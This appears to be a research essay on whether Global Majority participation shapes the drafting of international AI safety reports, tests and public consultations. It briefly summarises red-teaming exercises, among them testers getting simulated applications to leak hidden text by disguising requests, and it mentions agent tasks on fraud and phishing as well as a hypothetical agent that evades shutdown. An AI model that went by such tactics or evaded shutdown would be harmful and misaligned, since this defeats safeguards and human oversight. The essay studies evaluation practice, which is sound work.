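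The fourth claim, about diplomacy, comes from Abungu and colleagues, who argue that the stories Global South countries tell about a problem influence the rules the world adopts. In climate negotiations, a common story was that giving up fossil fuels would hinder growth. In patent disputes, it was that public health should come before intellectual property. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if these countries came to believe that highly capable AI was essential to their development.

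Iluobe and Selvan's fourteen strategies suggest that something close to this has happened, at least in Africa. The strategies express enthusiasm for AI in general and don't specifically call for the most capable systems, but a government that has promised growth through AI may be reluctant to support limits on it. The diplomatic claim therefore looks stronger than it did in 2023, while the claim about training looks weaker because about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is now in the United States and China.

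Others have expressed views similar to those of Abungu and his co-authors. Grace Chege, also of ILINA, gave a definition of safety close to the narrow one at the Brookings webinar, and people from Colombia and South Africa signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Their views fit Chinmayi Arun's idea of many Souths, while anyone looking for a single Southern view has to treat them as exceptions.

The people involved don't divide neatly into camps either, since someone can worry about both a catastrophe and whether a chatbot works in Kiswahili. Abungu and Adan also co-wrote the African agenda for AI safety, which lists many present harms. Chinasa Okolo, a critic of the field's focus on future scenarios, wrote a 2026 paper with Abungu and others on safety evaluations for Africa. Iluobe and Selvan cite that paper for the finding that tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African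 settings.

Training in safety research may have shaped the priorities of ILINA's members, and the survey that linked concern to familiarity with safety concepts gives this some support. But that is a weak reason to treat their views as evidence only about the field and not about Kenya, because training influences researchers in Berkeley just as much, and few people dismiss their opinions for it. Dismissing a Kenyan researcher's fear of catastrophe because it sounds foreign would also mean deciding in advance what somebody from Kenya can know, which is the mistake that critics of the field complain about.

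These examples show that some Global Majority researchers hold this position, but not how common it is. The critics' essays can't show how common the opposite view is either.

### The missing study

Nobody has yet asked comparable groups of AI researchers in many countries to judge the same concrete harms. A good study might recruit 100 researchers in each of 20 countries, 10 of them in the Global Majority, and question them in their working languages. With 2,000 people, differences between countries would account for only about 1% of the variation in answers by chance alone. The study should also record where people trained, what they work on and how well they know safety research, so that the effects of these factors aren't mistaken for effects of nationality.

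Everyone would judge the same cases, such as a chatbot that tells a tuberculosis patient to stop treatment, a model that helps someone build a pathogen, a welfare system without appeals, and an AI agent that evades shutdown. For each case, they would say how severe and likely the harm is and how much of a fixed budget they would spend on preventing it.

A share below about 5% on both questions, with similar averages in the Global Majority and elsewhere, would support the assumption that region makes little difference. The case for wider participation would then depend on fairness and on knowledge of local languages and institutions. A share above 20%, mostly from differences between the Global Majority and everyone else, would support the critics. If the share were that high but the countries didn't divide that way, both assumptions would be wrong, and a single seat for "the Global South"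 would represent very few people. The exact thresholds are debatable, so the researchers should set them before seeing any data.

Countries could agree on how dangerous each case is but disagree on what to spend. A small group of experts could then reasonably write the assessment of the evidence for everyone, but that agreement would not justify letting the group set the research agenda.

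## Does a more representative group write a different text?

Suppose a doctor from Kano joins a drafting group and wants it to treat dangerous medical advice in Hausa as a safety risk. Whether the finished text mentions that risk depends on when she gets to speak and who can overrule her. People who want a more representative group usually assume it would write a different text, while defenders of expert drafting tend to assume it would not, at least on the science. The drafting procedures and finished documents provide some evidence on both assumptions, but not enough to establish either.

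### Where a text can still change

Most international documents go through the same stages. Organisers set the scope, a few people write a first draft, others comment, someone settles the disagreements, and someone approves the final wording.

The doctor's task gets harder at each stage. While the scope is still being decided, she needs only one sentence saying that the document covers harm from AI in ordinary use. Once a draft has chapters on cyberattacks and loss of control, she has to persuade the writers to add another, supply the evidence and perhaps suggest what to cut. At the approval stage, she can usually only accept or reject the whole text, and few people would reject a long report over one missing paragraph.

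| Document | Who wrote the draft | Who could comment | Who decided the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Planning committee of eight | All participants, in several rounds | Not stated |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Writing team | Outside specialists, then national nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups | Writing team, under the chair |
| UN panel's preliminary report, 2026 | The 40 members, with UN drafting support | Wider consultation planned for after publication | The 40 members |
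| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Not public | Governments | Governments |

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe how the committee for the Singapore Consensus sent a consultation draft to all participants, who responded in writing and in person. The aim was to "synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". Seeking broad consensus favours ideas that many participants already work on. A proposal that only two participants know enough to defend can be dropped without anyone opposing it.

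The 2026 edition started from the 2025 text and its agenda. Bengio and colleagues attribute the main changes to events. They made societal resilience (preparing society for AI failures and misuse) a fourth main area because incidents were increasing, and they added a companion report on AI agents that draws on input from frontier developers. This gave developers an extra way to contribute to the text. The account of the process mentions no similar arrangement for the hospitals and ministries that buy AI.

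One small addition shows how hard it is to trace influence. The 2026 section on testing lists safety benchmarks "across many languages" as an open problem, while the 2025 version did not mention languages. Urvashi Aneja, whose network develops multilingual benchmarks, took part in 2026 but not in 2025. She may have proposed the bullet point, but somebody from the host country could equally have done so, since Singapore has four official languages and its own interest in such tests. We can't tell who proposed it without the comments.

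The International AI Safety Report brings in national nominees later than the table might suggest. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists review early drafts, and the nominees then see a consolidated draft at the same time as companies and civil society groups. The scope is settled by then. A nominee from Nigeria who wanted to bring back the first edition's material on bias would be asking to change that scope, which is hard to present as "technical feedback only". The writers could reject her request without disputing her evidence.

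A good reason to give writers this much discretion is that it stops a government from deleting findings it dislikes. But it also lets writers reject changes from everyone else, including people with good objections.

The UN panel's members had much more control. Between their first meeting in March 2026 and the report's release on 1 July, they held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They had full discretion over the content, and the report describes its content as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in every detail. The doctor from Kano would have had considerable influence as a member but almost none as an outsider.

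### What four documents count as a risk

The table compares the Singapore Consensus, the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel's report and the declaration from the New Delhi summit, all from 2026. For the Singapore Consensus, "priority" means the harm is among the seven areas it singles out for policymakers. The consensus may discuss other harms elsewhere.

| Harm | Singapore Consensus | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | New Delhi declaration |
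|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Priority | Own section | Covered | Security in general terms |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Priority | Own section | Listed as an evidence gap; military uses excluded | Absent |
| Loss of control | Priority | Own section | Covered | Absent |
| Sexual imagery made without consent | Priority | Part of a section | Covered | Absent |
| Effects on jobs | Not a priority | Own section | Covered in the economic domain | Skills and retraining only |
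| Bias and discrimination | Not a priority | Dropped after the first edition | Covered | Absent |
| Environmental damage | Not a priority | Dropped after the first edition | Covered | Energy efficiency only |
| Failures in neglected languages | One research problem | Mentioned | Covered at length | Absent |

The UN panel's report covers the widest range of topics, in seven domains: AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance and reliability. It is also the only one of the four that comes close to covering the harms that Global Majority critics have listed.

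Besides the antibiotic error, its examples from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, include a translation that turned smallpox into syphilis. The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted and tested them for the local language and culture. It adds that safeguards against misuse may not fit local patterns of use, giving the example of an East African scam that relies on mobile money. It also cites an estimate that people have used AI to make sexualised images of 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries.

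Two of the panel's choices affect the definition of safety. The panel lists bias as an alignment problem, together with deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and loss of control, so research on discrimination is no longer treated as a separate field from safety. It also argues that evaluators should test the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, instead of the model alone. Orembo made much the same argument when she separated model risks from deployment risks.

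The panel kept the narrow concerns alongside these. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. This offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that a more representative group would stop worrying about catastrophe.

The New Delhi declaration suggests the opposite. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed it, including 12 in Africa and 13 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The text does not contain the words "risk", "harm", "safety" or "bias". Its passage on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported that critics called the declaration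 too generic to protect the public.

Part of the reason may be that 90 governments can only agree on a vague text. The United States endorsed this declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris, and Brookings (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary, nonbinding cooperation. But the declaration is more specific about affordable access to AI, skills and economic growth. It devotes whole sections to these subjects, which African governments also emphasise in their national strategies. Global Majority governments may have got much of what they wanted, even though critics in their own countries wanted something else.

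### Mandate and membership

The UN panel may have written a broader report because of its mandate, not because its members came from 37 countries. The General Assembly had told the panel to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI outside the military domain, whereas the International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit about frontier AI, and the Singapore meetings were about technical research. Under the UN panel's mandate, the International AI Safety Report would also have had to cover schools and farming.

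To separate the effect of a group's membership from that of its mandate, one would need to compare groups that differ in only one of these, and two comparisons come close.

One comparison is between the two editions of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired both, so the change in scope explains much of the difference in the harms they cover. But the writers also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scope. Chinasa Okolo, one of the field's Global Majority critics, was in the writing group for the first edition but not the second.

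The Singapore Consensus changed in the opposite way. Its scope stayed about the same in 2026, while the share of ordinary contributors based in North America and Europe fell sharply. The text still concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and most of its new material follows the year's incidents. This is only weak evidence that membership has little effect, because the new contributors still included almost nobody from Africa or Latin America.

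The groups also overlap, so the four documents are not independent. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Leslie Teo, the panel's Singaporean member, contributed to the 2026 consensus. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly, including for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear.

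The citations also suggest that members influenced the text through their own research, but their nationalities would not have predicted who contributed the Global Majority material. The panel's claim that more than 1,000 languages are ready for inclusion in AI comes from a study co-authored by Anna Korhonen, the panel's Finnish member. Another source for its argument about neglected languages is a paper on African languages led by Tuka Alhanai, the member from the United Arab Emirates.

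If the mandate is the stronger influence on the text, representation may still matter a great deal when the mandate is being negotiated. All 193 member states could take part in negotiating the UN panel's mandate. A country with no researcher on the panel may have done more for the report's coverage of health and farming by helping to keep that mandate broad than it could have by having a chapter author.

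### Who is missing from the definition of AI

The UN panel has a broad membership and a broad mandate, but its report's most basic definition still drew complaints. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and infer how to produce outputs from their inputs. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this definition leaves out the people who build the systems and choose their goals.

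Salvaggio compares the UN panel's definition with three earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD wrote of "human-defined objectives" and of systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's AI Act restored the idea that someone designs a system to be autonomous, but did not mention who sets its objectives. The UN panel mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio links this omission to Bengio's concern with existential risk. He thinks that concern draws attention to the system and away from the people who structured it.

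The criticism matters for the doctor in Kano. If a model gives dangerous advice in Hausa, a reader of this definition might see this as a limitation of the technology. A definition that mentioned developers would make it easier to ask who released the model without testing it in Hausa.

Salvaggio probably relies too heavily on one definition. Elsewhere, the panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and make many decisions about data, safeguards and release internally. He also quotes its statement that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions". His explanation is speculative, since the panel has published no drafts showing who proposed the wording. But the example counts against the expectation that diversity will fix a text. The panel, with 37 nationalities, left people out of its definition even though the OECD, with its mostly wealthy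 members, had included them in 2019.

### Attending a summit and changing its text

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) find in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that wider participation in summits has mostly not brought influence. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, wrote the paper with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi.

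Their evidence comes from several summits. Few civil society groups got into Bletchley. The Paris organisers set up working groups and a steering committee that included outsiders, but these had uneven influence, and access to the main summit was restricted. New Delhi was the most open. The Indian government created working groups and expert groups, put civil society sessions on the main programme and let in the public. The Initiative's own side event drew more than 400 people. But civil society representatives could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives.

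Organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak on panels, but the groups have no established way to get a proposal from a panel into the declaration. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox". The summits have no permanent secretariat, and each host makes its own arrangements. Nobody checks whether governments have kept their promises from the previous summit.

The history of the New Delhi text supports them. A revised draft in a Council of the European Union document dated 10 February 2026, six days before the summit opened, matches the final declaration apart from spelling and grammar. On 20 February India's IT minister announced "huge consensus" on the declaration but would not give details, and the text was still unpublished the next afternoon, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). Panelists that week were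 therefore discussing a text they couldn't read, which governments had already finished.

Outsiders may still have had some influence. The draft of 10 February was a revision, and the Indian working groups may have contributed to earlier versions. Hickok and colleagues also credit wider engagement with bringing sovereignty and equity into the discussion. They think that India, as the first Global Majority host, shifted the agenda towards Global Majority needs, though a host can do that before other participants arrive. Hickok and colleagues also have a stake in the result, since their organisations want a larger role, and they did not compare particular submissions with the final wording.

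### The Geneva dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It is a meeting for governments and other groups and is separate from the scientific panel. The panel's report was supposed to give participants a common starting point. The panel has said it will take the meeting's outcomes into account, and its next annual report will inform the second session, in New York.

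Before the meeting, the Tech Global Institute, a policy organisation focused on the Global Majority, sent the UN a list of requests. According to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*, the institute asked for regional consultations, interpretation, money for grassroots groups to take part, and a way to track whether commitments are carried out. On testing, it proposed regional units to audit AI systems, benchmarks in more languages, and a duty on developers to disclose failure rates by language and gender.

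These requests address different stages. Interpretation and travel money help people attend and comment. Regional consultations could do more if they took place before the agenda was fixed. Tracking commitments would show whether governments kept their promises, but not what happened to the comments people sent in. To show that, the organisers would have to publish each comment with a reply. This would be easier with the standard way of handling contributions that Hickok and colleagues call for.

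Language was an obstacle in Geneva. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page offers the executive summary in the UN's six official languages but the full report only in English and French. The panel released the report on 1 July, so a delegate who worked in Spanish or Arabic had only the summary to read in that language, and five days to read it before the meeting. The full report contains the Tigrinya example and most of the other material on neglected languages.

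Visas are a documented problem in AI research more generally. In November 2019 the BBC reported that Canada had refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, in Vancouver. No comparable public count exists for the AI safety meetings, so nobody knows how many people missed them because of visas. The effect of cost is even harder to document, because people who can't afford to travel seldom apply. Hickok and colleagues expect fewer people from the Global Majority to attend the 2027 summit in Geneva unless organisers make a special effort, and they note that late decisions about hosts make it difficult for small groups to plan and raise money.

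Researchers can comment online without needing a visa or air fare. This doesn't help much if the draft is available only in English, or if the important bargaining happens informally in person.

### What happened at the climate panel

The IPCC, the climate panel that the Group of 77 wanted the UN's AI panel to resemble, has dealt with these problems since 1988. It has a much more elaborate procedure than any of the AI bodies, and outsiders can check more of it.

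Governments first agree on a report's outline. They and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected bureau chooses among them. The rules call for at least one author from a developing country in each chapter team, and normally two or more. Each of the three working groups usually has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. A trust fund pays for travel to meetings for people from developing countries. Experts review the first draft, then experts and governments review the second. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments before the summary for policymakers goes to governments for approval.

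The share of IPCC authors from developing countries and countries with economies in transition has risen under these rules, from 37% for the fifth assessment to 44% of the 721 authors picked in 2018 for the sixth.

It is less clear whether this changed the reports. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera et al., 2016) traced the careers of the people who wrote the fifth assessment's volume on reducing emissions. Many had trained at American and British institutions, and a small group regularly published together. The study concluded that broader geographical participation may not bring as wide a range of viewpoints as people had assumed. This evidence is indirect, because the study did not examine how each author affected the text. But it gives reason to suspect the same of the UN's AI panel, where several African members work in Europe or North America.

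Developing-country governments have changed the summaries. At the approval meeting for the same volume in Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Several emerging economies had objected to them, partly because such groupings could affect who had to cut emissions under the next climate treaty. The figures remained in the full report. This is strong evidence that a representative body can write a different text, and it also illustrates why the International AI Safety Report keeps governments away from the final wording.

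### Mother Earth at the biodiversity panel

The best example of Southern participants changing how a field defines its subject comes from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments set up in 2012. Its expert panel has 25 members, five from each UN region.

IPBES began by writing a conceptual framework, consisting of a diagram and a set of definitions for later assessments to use. Early versions relied on "ecosystem services", the benefits people get from nature. *Framing global biodiversity* (Borie and Hulme, 2015) describes how Bolivia objected that this language treated nature as something to price and trade. The framework that governments adopted in 2013 places "Mother Earth" and "living well in balance and harmony with Mother Earth" beside the scientific categories.

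A Southern co-chair also visibly influenced the platform's 2019 global assessment. The Argentine ecologist Sandra Díaz, one of its three co-chairs, was the leading advocate of "nature's contributions to people", a concept that gives culture and local knowledge a larger role. The assessment used this concept, but some ecologists replied that ecosystem services already covered the same ideas, so how much the new term changed the science is disputed.

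Bolivia succeeded because it objected while the definitions were still open. The equivalent in AI safety would have been a government insisting, before anyone wrote a chapter, that safety includes the harm people suffer in ordinary use. The IPBES case is limited, however, because a government made the argument, and Bolivian ecologists may or may not have agreed with it.

### Publishing the comments

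The IPCC publishes the review comments on its reports along with the authors' replies, including 78,007 comments on its 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change. If the AI bodies did the same, readers could find out whether Aneja proposed the bullet point on languages, and whether national nominees ever asked the International AI Safety Report to restore bias as a topic.

A simple count of accepted comments could be misleading, though. In an invented example, reviewers in Europe and in Africa send 100 comments each. The Europeans mostly accept the report's scope, so 80 of their comments are about wording and 20 are about scope. The Africans send 20 about wording and 80 about scope. The writers accept 70% of all comments on wording and 10% of all comments on scope, wherever they come from:

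accepted from Europe = 0.7 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 58

accepted from Africa = 0.7 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 22

The writers treated each kind of comment equally, but the African reviewers got far less of what they asked for. The fault would be the timing, because the organisers settled the scope before inviting people to discuss it. A useful record would therefore include the earliest outline and, for each comment, what it asked for, where the reviewer worked, what the writers did and why. Reviewers could ask the organisers to withhold their names if they feared their governments or employers.

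An experiment could show what a different group would have written from the start, which even a complete record couldn't. Researchers could recruit 20 small drafting groups and give them all the same evidence about AI. Ten groups would resemble the Singapore roster, and ten would come mainly from institutions in Africa, Latin America and South Asia. Half of each kind would get a narrow mandate to assess the risks of frontier AI, and the other half a broad one to assess harm from AI in use. Readers who didn't know who had written each text would then record which harms it covered and how it ranked them.

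If the texts differed mainly by mandate, Global Majority governments would do best to concentrate on the resolutions and terms of reference that set the mandate. If groups with the same mandate wrote clearly different texts, who writes them would matter too. Having five groups of each kind is important because even two groups with similar members will write somewhat different reports.

The UN panel plans to consult outside experts before its next report, due in May 2027. It could publish the outline now, without waiting for an experiment, and publish the comments and replies when the report comes out.

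## Consultations in which participants write the rules or the tests

Even if organisers replied publicly to every comment, they would still write the text themselves. A few have asked people from outside the usual institutions to choose a risk, write a test or vote on a rule. Researchers have mostly worked on tests, and members of the public on rules for how chatbots should behave. Regional bodies have written their own standards.

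### Nine countries choose what to test

In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies came to Singapore in November, and 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. Participants worked in English and eight Asian languages, including Hindi and Vietnamese, and the online round added Tamil.

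A partner institute in each country helped IMDA find the experts. The six experts from Japan belonged to two universities, a national research institute, the country's AI safety institute and a deep learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024). The exercise was therefore more for researchers and other specialists than for the general public. IMDA explains the scoring in detail but does not mention a fee for participants.

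One result shows why local testers matter. A tester asked a model for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, with suitable names. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif, matching stereotypes of Chinese, Indian and Malay people respectively. A tester from London could easily miss these stereotypes.

The experts decided which biases to look for at two online workshops in October. IMDA started from nine kinds of bias, adapted from an American benchmark called BBQ, and asked each participant for at least ten examples. The experts then voted on the three kinds that mattered most in their country. The Indian group put caste first, although it wasn't on the list. The South Koreans chose physical appearance, which BBQ includes but IMDA had left off its list.

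IMDA and Humane Intelligence chose the final categories, merging the votes into four shared ones and adding a fifth for biases specific to one country. Indian testers had written instructions to explore how the models handled caste. In the in-person round, testers flagged 198 answers in the fifth category, and annotators accepted 127 of them as biased. These totals also include appearance, age and other local biases, so they can't be used to judge how the models handled caste.

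IMDA promised to turn the data into benchmarks, which would have let developers check every new model for the same biases. In October 2025, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues wrote in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that Singapore's government was "actively pursuing" this kind of follow-up. They include staff of both organisers, so they were in a position to know. But no benchmark built from the challenge seems to have appeared since, and neither account mentions a developer that changed a model. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark with Singaporean public funding, covers Southeast Asia but not India, and IMDA cites it as evidence of gaps in multilingual safety, not as a product of the challenge.

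Another organisation could still adopt the caste test. IMDA published its instructions for testers and annotators, and reported that the Indian government's AI programme was considering a similar exercise in more Indian regions and languages. IIT Madras, the Indian partner, has since co-founded the Global South network, which plans multilingual benchmarks.

No delegation put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, even though Indonesian experts had described prejudice that links gay people with AIDS and immorality. Neither became a shared category, although testers could raise them under the open heading. Including more countries in the vote wouldn't have fixed this weakness, because people can know their country well and still rank a minority's problem low, and a partner institute that depends on its government may hesitate to nominate someone who would rank it high.

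IMDA reports "success rates" of 49% in English and 67% in the other languages. These are the shares of flagged answers that annotators accepted, not measures of how often the models were biased, and different people annotated each language. The finding that 86% of the accepted cases took a single prompt partly reflects the scoring rules, which gave three points for one prompt, one point for three prompts and nothing for four.

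The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) presents the challenge as a "bright spot" for cultural and linguistic diversity. The way the experts chose the biases deserves that praise, but readers learn little from it about what happened to the results.

### More countries, fewer choices

The second challenge, in January 2026, brought more than 80 people from 14 countries to Singapore. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines took part for the first time. Each partner institute nominated five people who spoke English and a regional language, and the best performers won token prizes.

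The subject had changed from bias to data leakage, and IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes no vote or workshop in which participants chose the new subject. IMDA worked this time with Terra Systems, an IT and security company. Participants had three hours to make seven simulated applications reveal hidden pieces of text in English and in their regional language. Partner institutes checked the translations without the testers, who would otherwise have seen the puzzles in advance.

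Participants had less control in 2026, but giving everyone the same seven puzzles let IMDA properly compare models and languages. That wasn't possible in 2024, when every tester wrote different prompts. Attempts that disguised the purpose of a request worked 59% of the time in regional languages and 48% in English. Attempts that relied on social and cultural cues worked 26% of the time in regional languages and 38% in English. A team that wrote its own puzzles in Khmer might have found leaks the organisers never thought of, but it couldn't have made that comparison.

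An organiser could have both by letting each country write one puzzle and giving all the puzzles to everyone. Translation would cost more. Some puzzles would make no sense abroad, which would be useful to know.

Officials from several Southeast Asian governments and from the French and South Korean testing institutes watched the 2026 challenge, according to IMDA's shorter summary, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). These observers had some power over rules, but IMDA doesn't report that any of them acted on what they saw.

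### Kenya's ten tasks

The international network of testing institutes published reports on three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses these reports to record what each member did, so readers can follow Kenya, the only African member, from one exercise to the next.

The published report on the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, names only its three leaders (the United States, Britain and Singapore), so Kenya's role is unknown. The pilot included results for Swahili and Yoruba, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Africans taking part in the analysis.

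The second exercise, in February 2025, tested two openly available models in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes translated 699 English prompts into the other nine languages. The prompts came from three existing datasets, by the industry consortium MLCommons, a Japanese research institute and Meta, and covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests and wrote the guide for judging the answers. Kenyan staff judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote up the results. They found that a model sometimes began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions.

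The members did change one rule. The guide had asked annotators to label each answer as acceptable or not, but some answers fitted neither label. After discussions among the institutes, Singapore added a "not applicable" label. Vij and colleagues don't say who suggested it, so it could have been Kenya or any other member.

In July 2025, Kenya wrote part of the test for the third exercise, which covered AI agents. Kenyan staff built ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools an agent needs to carry them out. France was the only other member, outside the two leaders, to contribute new tasks. Kenya's proposal therefore changed what an international safety test measured, and no national nominee is known to have achieved as much with the International AI Safety Report.

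Kenya influenced only the content of the tasks. Singapore ran them on its own platform, supplied the scoring guide and led the analysis. Automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and the disagreement was generally worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice scoring errors in Kiswahili had no control over the scorer. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran its tasks itself or had a right to run them again on a later model. No developer is known to have changed a model because of the tasks.

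Adan and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of authority. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it, while infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, money and access to models. Kenya gained a share of design authority but no infrastructure authority. They also looked at twelve African evaluation projects and found that those with only design authority were at most partly independent. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run a test as part of independence.

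The records of these exercises can't show that anyone shut Kenya out. Kenya didn't run models in any of them, but neither did Canada, a rich country, and both may have agreed to specialise in languages. Public reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Kenya would need computers and staff time to repeat the Kiswahili test of February 2025, but a formal right to do so hardly matters, because Vij and colleagues put the prompts online and anyone can download the two models.

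Such tests need not be expensive. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets in five languages, without a grant, using their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. It tests whether models can recognise positive and negative opinions, which is much easier to arrange than a test of an AI agent committing fraud. But its makers chose the subject, ran the models and published the results without asking anyone's permission.

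None of the twelve projects had access to a proprietary model before its release, so their evidence came too late to inform the developer's decision to release it. Adan and colleagues want each member of a joint exercise to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring. I expect organisers to resist the scoring proposal most, because results are hard to compare when each country scores them in its own way.

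### Asking the public

Members of the public have taken part in much larger numbers, mostly in exercises about how a chatbot should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, has run its Global Dialogues since 2024. In a typical round, it asks questions about AI to about a thousand people in more than 60 countries, recruited largely through a paid online panel. Participants write short answers and vote on one another's, and the organisers look for statements that people across regions and age groups support.

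These rounds are too small to represent individual countries. A thousand people spread evenly over 60 countries would be about 17 in each. If half of the 17 agreed with a statement, the margin of error would be about 24 percentage points either way, even if they were a random sample. An online panel isn't a random sample, because it leaves out people who lack a reliable connection or don't speak one of the languages offered. The dialogues are better evidence of what many kinds of people accept than of opinion in a single country, such as Nigeria.

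The project publishes its data, but it is hard to find a rule that changed because of a dialogue. The benchmarks it plans with the Global South network may put its methods to more direct use, since AI companies promised at the New Delhi summit to share usage data and work on multilingual benchmarks. At the network's launch, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could extend community-led tests to thousands of languages and keep them going, according to Digital Watch, but nobody there had a full answer.

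OpenAI's public-input exercise led to changes in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Collective Alignment* (2025), the company reported asking about a thousand people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. It compared the rankings with the Model Spec and proposed changes where the two disagreed. It adopted some of these changes and set others aside. For example, it turned down a proposal to let models tailor political content to particular groups, because of the risk of mass political targeting. Participants had to know English, and OpenAI chose the questions, wrote the proposals and decided which to accept.

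The clearest example of public suggestions reaching a released model comes from the United States. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to suggest principles for a chatbot and vote on them. One principle was that answers should be accessible and flexible for people with disabilities. Anthropic first trained an experimental model on the results. In 2024, it added a principle on disability rights from this work to the constitution of Claude 3, the list of principles it used in training. The same method could work in Nigeria or Peru, but a company would have to decide to use it there and keep what people proposed.

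Deliberative polls give people more time to think. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without the discussion. In an invented example, support for a rule rises from 40% to 55% among those who deliberate and from 40% to 45% in the control group:

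effect of deliberating = (55 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 10 percentage points

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run such polls on AI with Meta. The first, in 2023, covered Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a second, in 2024, covered India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They are good evidence of what people in those countries think after hearing the arguments, but Meta did not have to act on the results.

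None of this gives researchers much influence. A patient in Kano can say how cautious a chatbot should be, whether it should suggest a clinic and how it should talk about religion, but she can't be expected to notice that it gives the wrong length of treatment for tuberculosis, or to design a test that would catch the error. A company that surveys a thousand people learns something about their values, but it still hasn't consulted the Nigerian doctors and computer scientists who could tell it where the model fails. Conversely, the experts who went to Singapore had no mandate from the public.

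### Standards that start in a region

Regional bodies can write a whole text before they meet anyone else. The African Union's AI strategy drew on dozens of experts from across the continent, and the Union's Executive Council endorsed it in Ghana in July 2024. Okolo and Raji describe its four groups of risks:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies
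- system-level risks, such as bias and poor data protection
- structural risks, such as unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge

The African strategy sorts harms by their source and what they damage, whereas the EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The strategy has no separate category for loss of control over advanced AI. Governments had the final say over the text, so this is one of the few cases in which a Global Majority body decided for itself what counts as a risk. The strategy is not binding, but Okolo and Raji see it as a foundation for a later binding agreement.

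The Union's categories have had little visible influence outside Africa. The UN panel's report covers most of the same harms, but the panel's broad mandate could explain that, and no public evidence connects the report's categories to the Union's. Even the African agenda for AI safety by Segun and colleagues took its headings from the International AI Safety Report. That probably made the agenda easier for researchers already in the field to read, but it left the Union's categories unused.

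Timing may be part of the explanation. Unlike Bolivia's objection at the biodiversity platform, the African strategy came late, eight months after the Bletchley summit had set the terms for later summits and reports. The Union could do better with the UN panel by submitting its four groups before the panel settles the outline of its next report.

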